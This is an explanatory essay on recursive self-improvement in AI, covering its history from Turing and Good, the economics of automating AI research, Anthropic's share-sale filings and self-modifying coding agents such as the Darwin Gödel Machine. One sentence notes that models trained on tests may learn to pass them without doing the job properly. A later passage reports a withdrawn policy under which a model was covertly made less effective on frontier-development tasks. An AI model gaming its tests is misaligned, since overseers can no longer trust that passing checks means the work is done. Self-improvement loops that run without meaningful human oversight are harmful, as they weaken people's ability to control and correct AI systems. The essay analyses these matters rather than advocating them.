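# Recursive self-improvement through AI-written software: the threshold argument and the incentives of AI companies

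## The argument, its origins and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. Mathematicians began discussing it as a remote possibility in the 1950s. It became a practical matter when AI companies began to sell systems that write software. AI systems are themselves built largely out of software, so these companies can also use the tools they sell to develop their own AI. The threshold argument starts from this fact. Its proponents hold that AI good enough at writing software will speed up the development of better AI, that beyond some level of ability the process will sustain itself, and that competing companies have reason to push towards that level.

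AI research, in what follows, means all the work of making better AI systems: ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation. The companies call it AI R&D. In numbered form the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies gain by automating programming. (See "Why AI companies automate programming first".)
2. The same skill improves the software from which companies make AI. (See "What it means for AI to improve its own software".)
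3. Beyond some threshold the improvement sustains itself, so that progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human staff or in physical computing power. (See "The threshold if AI does all the research", "The threshold while people still do part of the work" and "Whether compute, data or time would stop the loop"; for measurements, "How much AI-written software has sped up AI research".)
4. Competing firms will approach that threshold and cross it. (See "Why companies press on, and what restrains them".)

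If all four premises hold, ordinary commercial competition leads to a self-sustaining acceleration of AI, whether or not any firm wants one for its own sake. But a critic can accept that coding tools make money and help the companies' own researchers, and still deny that the help compounds. Others may expect law, cost or fear to stop the firms before they reach the threshold, even if they accept that one exists. The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet observed the state it describes.

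### From Turing to the AI companies

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought they would do this by learning. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he thought, people should expect the machines to take control.

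The idea of a threshold comes separately from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began to study how a machine might build copies of itself in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion that there is a "critical size" below which each machine can only build something simpler than itself. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself.

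The British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines designing better machines could lead to runaway improvement. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates his first version to 1959. Good (1962) then proposed to educate a machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more probable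 than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, which counts against his timing but not against his inference.

The name "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call its origin unclear. They think it plausibly comes from the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it in texts of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote of "recursive self-enhancement". His default case was a single "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself that becomes superintelligent very quickly. He gave a reason to expect such speed in a blog post of 1 December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement". He argued that a process that can improve other processes, once turned on itself, "should either flatline or blow up" (quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry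 *Recursive Self-Improvement*), because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

Later economic work supports part of this. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, steady exponential growth from the loop alone requires an exact balance. If the loop is too weak for that balance, growth slows gradually rather than stopping, and a company that keeps adding staff and chips can make up the difference for a long time. Yudkowsky later treated the question as one of economics. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence results from using intelligence to produce it.

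These early texts mostly describe one machine that designs its successor, or one program that rewrites itself. LessWrong's entry lists neural networks, which AI companies now build, among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder. The process discussed today is more like an industrial one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors".

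In 2025 and 2026 recursive self-improvement became a practical question for AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them (over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, by that company's own count), which was not the case even a year earlier. The paper's list of authors is also some evidence of this change, since it includes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to automate AI research.

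### How companies make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write code to find the weights instead of choosing them by hand. The code starts the weights at random values, then repeatedly feeds the network some data, measures how badly the network predicted what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run does this over an enormous body of text, on thousands of chips at once. According to Chan and colleagues, current runs can last three months or more. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, such as worked answers or practice tasks that a computer can mark (for instance, writing a program that must pass its tests).

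Before a company commits its chips to a large training run, its researchers experiment by training many smaller models, each with some change to the data or the design of the network. They keep the changes that help and seem likely to keep helping at full size. After the run, they evaluate the result and often go back to fix the problems they find.

The finished weights are a file that does nothing until other software runs the model. That software also gives the model tools to open documents, search the web or execute commands. A coding agent is a model that uses such tools to write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help.

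Software is thus part of every stage, and the other inputs are mainly chips, electricity and buildings. Chan and colleagues count as software advances any improvement in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research. These include cheaper training on the same chips, better model-generated data and better research management. They expect these advances to feed back into research quickly, because a company can use an improved model to develop the next one almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. So when people speak of AI improving itself, they usually mean that a model improves either the code, data and methods used to produce later weights, or the tools around its existing weights.

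### Compute, efficiency and the economists' terms

Compute means computing power, and AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute is used for the long run, on thousands of chips, that produces a model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, for example by training fifty small models to compare fifty mixtures of data. Inference compute is used to run finished models, such as a coding agent working overnight on a bug. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Automated research needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and experimental compute to test their ideas, so a company with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between the two.

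Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when a new method gets the same result from half the compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. They caution that a fuller account would also cover what models can do in practice and how some methods help more at large scale than at small.

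An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes, with everything else held fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields about 41% more discoveries. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more efficiency raises a model's ability by 0.5%, and 1% more ability raises the rate of discovery by 1.2%, then 1% more efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.6% through its effect on ability. The economists measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it.

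Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with a coding agent and a junior programmer writing routine code. Two inputs are complements if each is worth little without the other, like an idea for a better network and the compute to test it. Having ten times as many ideas with no more chips mostly means that more ideas wait to be tested. A bottleneck is an input that limits the result however much the others grow. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute of a training run. AI that cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing will nearly double the efficiency of the whole run, but it can't raise efficiency much further until it also improves the other step.

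### Four meanings of "the threshold"

Writers on this subject use "the threshold" for at least four different things:

- useful software: AI can write programs that people want to use;
- cost parity: AI does some research tasks as well and as cheaply as people;
- full automation: AI can do every task of AI research as well and as cheaply as people;
- a self-sustaining loop: AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human staff or physical compute.

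Only the self-sustaining loop makes the third premise of the argument true, and none of the other conditions entails it.

Software can be useful without causing recursive self-improvement. If a coding tool made all AI research run twice as fast but never got better, it would be worth a great deal to an AI company, but progress would stay at double speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of the tool would have to add enough to the speed-up.

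If AI reaches cost parity on only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit how much it can speed up the work. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six spent on programming and four on choosing the question, waiting for experiments and judging the results. If AI cuts the programming time to zero, the project still takes four weeks. The project is then 2.5 times as fast, and better programming can't speed it up further.

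Full automation makes the inference look much safer because no human task remains to slow the research, but the inference still requires an assumption about how quickly the research gets harder. For example, suppose that AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each further doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes a year and a half and the third takes two and a quarter years, so progress continues but slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and progress keeps speeding up. Economists summarize this balance in a single number, the return to research effort, whose critical value is 1.

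Good's ultraintelligent machine meets the condition of full automation by definition, so it could design a better machine. But, as Cunningham and colleagues object, his intelligence explosion does not follow if ideas become harder to find fast enough or if some bottleneck weakens the loop. They also caution that even where AI could do all the research at equal cost, regulation or slow adoption might keep people involved.

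A strong enough loop could sustain itself while people still did some of the research. In the same models, a loop is self-sustaining if, with staff and compute held fixed, a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of improvement per month by more than one per cent. (At exactly one per cent, monthly improvement grows in proportion to efficiency, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.) A loop could also meet this condition for a while and then stop meeting it. For example, if AI is good at tuning the low-level programs that run on the chips, but those programs already reach half of their possible speed, AI can at most double their speed before the gains end.

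An "intelligence explosion" is a further claim, and authors define the term differently. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less, which is also its meaning in the following sections. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A loop could sustain itself without producing either if each year's progress were only a little faster than the last.

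## Why AI companies automate programming first

Programmers are numerous and expensive, so an AI company can make money by selling software that does part of their work. That alone would make the first premise fairly safe to accept. It is also easier to train a model to program because a computer can check whether a program works. AI companies have detailed records of how their own engineers work, and they can use a coding agent themselves before any customer does. Finally, automating programming could speed up a company's research and help it stay ahead of its rivals.

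Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 so it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI, its main rival, has so far filed its prospectus only confidentially. Anthropic's incentives may be stronger than those of Google and Meta, because it earns nearly all of its revenue from AI and they have other large businesses.

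### What customers pay

A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table gives the main figures in billions of dollars. The figures for the two half-years appear in The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and the third-quarter revenue and loss appear in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

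| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.3 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | about 9.8 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half gives an inferred third-quarter cost of about $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on compute in the previous six months. Compute fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, then rose to about 58% in the third quarter.

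It is harder to say how much of the revenue comes from programming. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. By December, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, according to the Russian site vc.ru (2025). Anthropic's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.1 billion (the year's $4.6 billion minus revenue from the first three quarters), or about $8 billion a year. Claude Code therefore brought in roughly an eighth of the company's revenue at that time. This understates programming's share because it leaves out what other firms paid to run Claude in their own coding tools.

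Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* attributes much of the growth in 2026 to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, without separating the two. Programming is probably still a large part of the total, but the accounts don't prove that it is the largest.

The market turned out to be much bigger than Anthropic had planned for. In 2025 the company projected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

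Revenue rose by 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only about 47% from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and went through the prospectus at length, instead thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time: users disliked several of the Claude releases, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

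Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. That is hard to reconcile with saturation, though a company selling shares has a strong incentive to say it. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It probably wouldn't have done that if its customers were losing interest, unless it wanted the chips mainly for research. On balance Mowshowitz's explanation seems better, but one quarter is too little evidence to be sure.

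### Work that a computer can mark

Suppose a company wants to train a model to fix bugs. It takes a program with a known bug and a set of tests that the fixed program must pass. The model attempts the fix a hundred times, and a computer runs the tests on each attempt, which may take a few seconds. If nine attempts pass, the training code adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like those nine more likely. Nobody has to read any of the attempts, so the company can repeat this with a very large number of programs for little more than the price of the compute.

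A model that drafts contracts is harder to train, because a lawyer would need days to read a hundred drafts and a second lawyer might rank them differently. The company could use another model to grade the drafts, but then the training would be limited by how well that model evaluates contracts. In programming, a failed test also often comes with an error message, so the model can correct its code and try again within the same exercise.

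Tests only cover what their author thought of. A model may learn to pass them without doing the job properly, or write a program that works today but that no one can maintain next year. Some AI research is also harder to check than code. A computer can measure in minutes whether code runs faster on a chip, but a company may need weeks of experiments to learn whether a new neural network design still helps at full size, and there is no test for choosing which designs to try. The ease of checking code is therefore a good explanation of why programming came first, but weak evidence that the rest of AI research will be automated at the same pace.

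Companies' records of their own work could help with some of those parts. Software firms store every change to their code, usually with a note on its purpose, the reviewer's comments and the test results. An AI company has all of this for the kind of program it most wants its models to write, along with logs of failed experiments. These records show an engineer's first attempt, a reviewer's objections and the revised version. That process is closer to what a coding agent must learn to do than published code, which mostly shows only the finished version.

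This advantage may change as agents write more of the code. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A record made mostly by the model contains fewer examples of how people solve problems, but it still shows which of the model's changes engineers accepted and which they sent back.

### The company as its own first customer

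Engineers at an AI company need coding agents themselves, so the company can learn what to build from its own staff, while an ordinary software firm has to find out what its customers need. The engineers notice an agent's faults within hours and sit near the people who can fix them. They can also use a model before the company has made it safe or cheap enough to sell.

Willison reproduces a chart from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that tracks the daily dollar value of the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents. The value was near zero in February 2026, about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days would come to $150,000 per researcher. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not measure what OpenAI gained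 from this use, because a company can spend a great deal on a tool that helps only a little.

Anthropic gave its investors a more concrete example in its share-sale video, which Willison transcribed. In it, co-founder Tom Brown describes moving Claude to AMD chips. Each make of chip needs its own "kernels", the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. Adapting to a new make used to take dozens of engineers several months. This time, Brown says, the company gave the job to its model Mythos, which had Claude running on AMD chips in three days and wrote or adapted nearly all of the kernels.

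Brown was seeking money from his audience, and he did not say how well those kernels performed against ones that engineers had refined for months. But the commercial value is clear, because a company that can move its models from one make of chip to another within days can buy whichever chips are available and bargain with every supplier.

Brown puts more weight on what he calls compute multipliers, discoveries that raise algorithmic efficiency. He says these multipliers stack, with each new one adding to the effect of those before it. Even a small multiplier, one that cut Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 by 10%, would have saved the company about $0.9 billion.

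### What a faster laboratory is worth

A hypothetical firm illustrates how this internal gain compares with sales. It spends $6 billion a year on research, of which $2 billion goes to staff and $4 billion to compute and everything else. A coding agent then doubles what each staff member gets done, while the supply of chips stays the same.

To find the effect on research output we need its elasticity with respect to staff effort. If the firm has already divided its budget well, the last dollar it spends on staff buys as much research as the last dollar it spends on chips (otherwise it would move money from one to the other). In that case, the elasticity equals the staff's share of the cost, here one third. Research output is then proportional to

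(staff effort)^(1/3) × (other inputs)^(2/3),

and doubling staff effort multiplies it by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The firm gets 26% more research. To buy that much extra research without the agent, it would have had to spend 26% more, which is about $1.6 billion a year. It gains this before it sells the agent to anyone.

A more cautious way to value the same gain is to calculate how much a firm would save by producing the same amount of research as before. If staff effort costs half as much and the firm reallocates its budget accordingly, the total cost falls by a factor of 1.26 to about $4.8 billion, saving $1.2 billion.

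The agents also cost money to run. If the firm has 4,000 research staff who cost $500,000 each, and each uses agents at the rate OpenAI's median researcher had reached in late August, the agents would cost $0.6 billion a year. That would leave a net gain of about $1 billion on the first valuation.

The result depends heavily on the staff's share of the budget. If staff made up only a sixth of the cost, the same doubling would raise output by 12%. A firm that spends most of its research money on chips thus gains less from better programmers, human or artificial, unless they find ways to make the chips do more. The example also takes the doubling for granted. (What companies have actually measured is the subject of "How much AI-written software has sped up AI research".)

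Neither valuation includes the advantage over competitors, which may be the largest part of the value. AI models go out of date quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The same article cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by only about four months. Competition is also pushing prices down. OpenAI cut one of its prices to a fifth in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot offers a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

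If free models caught up exactly four months after each release, a company that released a new model every six months would spend two of every six months selling something customers could match with a free download. If faster research let it release every four months, it would always stay ahead of the free models. Real customers don't switch so promptly, and they pay for reliability and support as well as ability. Still, when a product keeps its lead for a few months, finishing research one month sooner is worth much more than the month of salaries it saves.

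### "Closing the loop" and the plans of the companies

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 before the company released its accounts, describes where Anthropic thinks automating programming leads. It divides the company's history into stages, from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "closing the loop", agents would be able to build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. Anthropic dates this stage "20XX" and says it is not inevitable.

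In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, this statement to future shareholders would support the first premise more directly than any sales figure.

His summary is a paraphrase, however, and statements reported from the filing are more guarded. The June essay describes a closed loop as one that needs no people. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the amended filing says that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. The company therefore seems to be offering its investors a loop that still includes people, at least for now.

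Yeni Şafak quotes a warning that Anthropic's precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious firms. This is the closest that press reports come to a forecast that Anthropic would lose to its rivals, though it is much weaker. But slower improvement could easily lead to that outcome for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

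Anthropic also expects to get closer to the loop soon. The amended filing contains a new warning, quoted by Rijo, that the company "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it wrote for itself. The warning concerns future models, and Anthropic has not found that any current model meets the definition.

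Lawyers fill the risk section of a prospectus with whatever might go wrong, because a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue over it. A warning there is therefore weak evidence of what the company expects. The video for investors is biased the other way, toward optimism. Brown says in it that the discovery of compute multipliers can speed up further "as we approach recursive self-improvement", and that Claude will come to discover them entirely by itself. The agreement between the two documents still carries some weight, since Anthropic presents automated research to the same investors as both a source of profit and a hazard.

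Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A later section ("Why companies press on, and what restrains them") discusses how this affects its willingness to slow down.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI sets March 2028 as the target date for its own version of the goal, an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day that also discussed recursive self-improvement, and Willison remarked that the idea seemed to have become OpenAI's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, formerly the company's first aim). The target is evidence of what OpenAI wants and where it will spend its money, but much weaker evidence of whether it will succeed.

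### Whether research is the main prize

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and a smaller part by automating research. Economists attribute much of the past growth in output per worker to accumulating capital, such as machines and buildings, and only some of it to deliberate research. Research staff are also a small part of the workforce, so AI that could do everyone else's job would have far more work to do.

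They also argue that we should expect AI to spread widely through the economy before it fully automates research. A researcher's job requires abstract reasoning, practical skills, coordination with other people and work on long projects whose goals shift along the way. An AI system that could do all of this could probably do many other jobs too.

Anthropic's accounts give them some support on how much money is at stake. The hypothetical firm gained about $1.6 billion a year from using the agent itself. Even doubled or tripled to fit a larger research budget, that is far less than the $17 billion that Anthropic took from customers in a single quarter. Anthropic has also signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Understanding AI estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.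 Coding tools alone may not bring in that much, so Anthropic has a strong reason to move into other kinds of office work.

But the first premise requires only that companies gain by automating programming, and they do, whether the gain comes from customers or from their own research. Also, Erdil and Barnett are writing about value to the economy as a whole, not to a single firm. If several firms compete to sell broad automation, the one with the best model takes a large part of the market, and faster research is one way to get the best model. Having the best model is worth more when the market for automating ordinary work is larger.

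Their point about timing is a stronger objection, though to a different part of the threshold argument. If fully automating research requires nearly all the skills that people use at work, then success at coding is a poor guide to how close full automation is. Companies could make a lot of money from coding agents for many years while people still did the parts of research that determine its pace.

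### One stock of chips

A chip that answers a customer's question cannot test a research idea at the same moment, so the two uses compete. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware works out an approximate one from the accounts. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion, or at most 27% of its compute bill, on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion, about 66%, went to training, research and its own use of Claude. (Free access for the public makes up most of the rest.)

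These figures imply that each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. After the cost of serving, partner fees and marketing, about $4.50 remained. Customers were waiting for more, so Anthropic could apparently have earned several dollars immediately for every dollar of compute it moved from research to customers. It still kept two thirds of its compute in research.

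The $7 is an average, and the next customer in the queue would probably have paid less. A long training run also ties up thousands of chips for months, so the company can't rent them out for a few hours at a time. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic expects its research to be worth more than the sales it gives up. It may expect this without counting on a self-sustaining loop, since a company whose models sell for six months has to keep making new ones.

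Over a longer period, spending on both uses of compute has grown. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, spending on compute for customers grew 2.3-fold, while spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Customers' share of the total fell from as much as 44% to 27%, even as revenue grew 14-fold. Serving customers has not left too little compute for research, because the revenue helps pay for more chips and each answer has become cheaper to produce.

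Selling conflicts with research in a second way, which more chips would not fix. Anyone who can buy a good coding agent can use it to build a competing model. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and in June 2026 the company tried to enforce the ban without telling users when it was being applied. When it released Claude Fable 5, Willison reports, it announced safeguards that would covertly make the model less effective at certain tasks in frontier model development, such as designing the software for large training runs. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested loudly, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

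## What it means for AI to improve its own software

The second premise of the threshold argument is that the skill customers pay for also improves the software companies use to make AI. Unlike an ordinary program, whose abilities are all in its code, a language model has most of its abilities in its weights, which nobody knows how to write by hand. A model that rewrote the code that runs it would therefore at best become faster and cheaper to run, and it would give much the same answers.

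AI-written code can make AI better by improving the training of later models or the tools around a finished model (engineers call the code for these tools a "scaffold" or "harness"). A better training program benefits a successor rather than the model that wrote it. A few experimental systems alter weights directly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention one, GENOME, that applies a kind of artificial evolution to a small add-on set of weights.

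The cases that people call self-improvement therefore differ a great deal:

- a tool helps people make the next tool, as compilers and chip-design software do;
- AI edits the tools around a fixed model;
- AI makes training cheaper;
- AI designs and trains a successor.

### Competing definitions

In June 2026 Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Only the last case on the list meets this definition, and Anthropic said AI had not reached it.

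Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, complain that authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in history. Cunningham and colleagues therefore study self-sustaining acceleration instead, which is about the pace of progress, while Anthropic's definition is about who does the work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work, and it applies the term whether the AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system.

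Yudkowsky's criterion is whether a system improves its ability to make improvements, as well as its performance at other tasks. His 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and who plans to spend the $500. His yearly income from the bond will stay the same for as long as he renews it, but it would pass $800 after ten years if he reinvested each payment at the same 5%. Researchers who save ten hours a week with a coding tool would likewise be reinvesting if they used those hours to build a better tool, rather than spending them on other things.

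Yudkowsky also expressed the difference as two equations. If people improve a technology from outside, its level y depends only on time, so y = F(t). If the technology improves itself, its level sets the rate of improvement, so dy/dt = F(y). The second equation does not guarantee acceleration. If F is constant, y grows linearly. If F is proportional to y, growth is exponential, and if F falls to zero at some level, progress stops there. In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky accepted that such a process "can bottleneck for a billion years". Another participant replied that this left open which kinds of AI would follow the second equation at all.

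Yudkowsky's definition is the most useful one here because we can apply it to a single change without determining how much of the work people still do. We can ask whether each change improves the ability to make the next one, and where the gain stops.

### Compilers and chips

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a chip. Suppose a new compiler makes every program run 30% faster. A compiler is itself a program, so its programmers can run it on its own source code and get a compiler that works 30% faster. But the faster compiler produces the same instructions as before, so running it on its own code again changes nothing. Yudkowsky gave self-optimizing compilers as his example of a recursion that does not lead to runaway improvement. The programmers spend a little less time waiting for results and can write the next version slightly sooner, but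 they still have to supply every new idea.

Chip-design software does better on this test. Engineers use it to design faster chips, which can then run more demanding design software. Chips have improved enormously over the decades this loop has operated, but the loop has never sustained itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in semiconductors, as in agriculture, a 1% larger stock of ideas raises the rate of new discoveries by well under 1%. The industry kept up steady growth only by putting ever more people and money into research. A change can therefore make the next one easier even when the loop is too weak to keep going without more outside help.

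### Rewrites that a machine can prove

The purest version of a self-rewriting program is a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out in 2003 and describes in *Gödel Machines*. The machine's starting software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal, a utility function that assigns a number to how well things go. According to his later overview, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, the axioms also cover whatever is known about the machine's environment.

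The starting software includes a proof searcher, which systematically generates pairs of a possible proof and a program that would rewrite the machine. The machine carries out a rewrite when the searcher finds a valid proof that doing so now will yield more utility than continuing to search for alternatives. Schmidhuber therefore claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. A rewrite can change any part of the code, and may even destroy the proof searcher if the machine has proved that this would help.

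The Gödel machine can thus improve every aspect of how it improves itself, but only through rewrites it can prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. In practice, finding proofs becomes infeasible well before this theoretical limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how its model was trained and on the task, and no one knows how to prove which will happen.

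### Rewrites that a machine can only test

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code by experiment instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one simple coding agent, built around an existing model, with a command line and a file editor. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its benchmark score, even if it did worse than its parent. The system keeps weaker agents because some lead to better ones later.

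After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software. The agent's useful inventions were modest. It learned to view files by line, replace small pieces of text, and make several attempts at a problem, with a model choosing the best.

In the most relevant comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents solved problems but never edited their successors. This version improved early but soon tapered off. Better coding agents therefore seem to have become better at improving coding agents, which is the second premise on a small scale.

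The size of the gain is less certain. On the other benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. An agent that comes first among many on a small test has usually had some luck, so the 50% on SWE-bench, which also comes from a subset, is probably somewhat high. But some of the improvement carried over from one benchmark to the other. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20%.

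The gain was limited by what the experiment held fixed. The model's weights never changed, and people wrote the rules for choosing agents and deciding which to keep. When the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the evolved agent, it reached 59.5%, while the original agent with the same model scored only 19%. The better tools thus helped more with a better model, but the system had no way to make one. The researchers left retraining to future work because of its cost, and a single run took about two weeks even without it. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, the best models had little room left to improve on SWE-bench. Companies achieved this mostly by making new models, though they also improved the tools.

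Later systems change some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are instead of by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that the evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolve together with the agents. Hyperagents comes closer to Schmidhuber's design because, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it also lets the system edit the procedure it uses to make changes.

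Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They find that today's self-improvement loops level off quickly and depend on outside benchmarks. This may be partly because each system could change only a small part of itself. But models also judge their own work unreliably, and letting them edit more of the system will not fix that by itself.

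### Making training cheaper

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has affected the training of a commercial model. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how two Gemini models, a faster one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, propose programs. A computer runs and scores each program, and the system uses the good ones as a basis for new proposals. This works only on problems where a computer can do the scoring.

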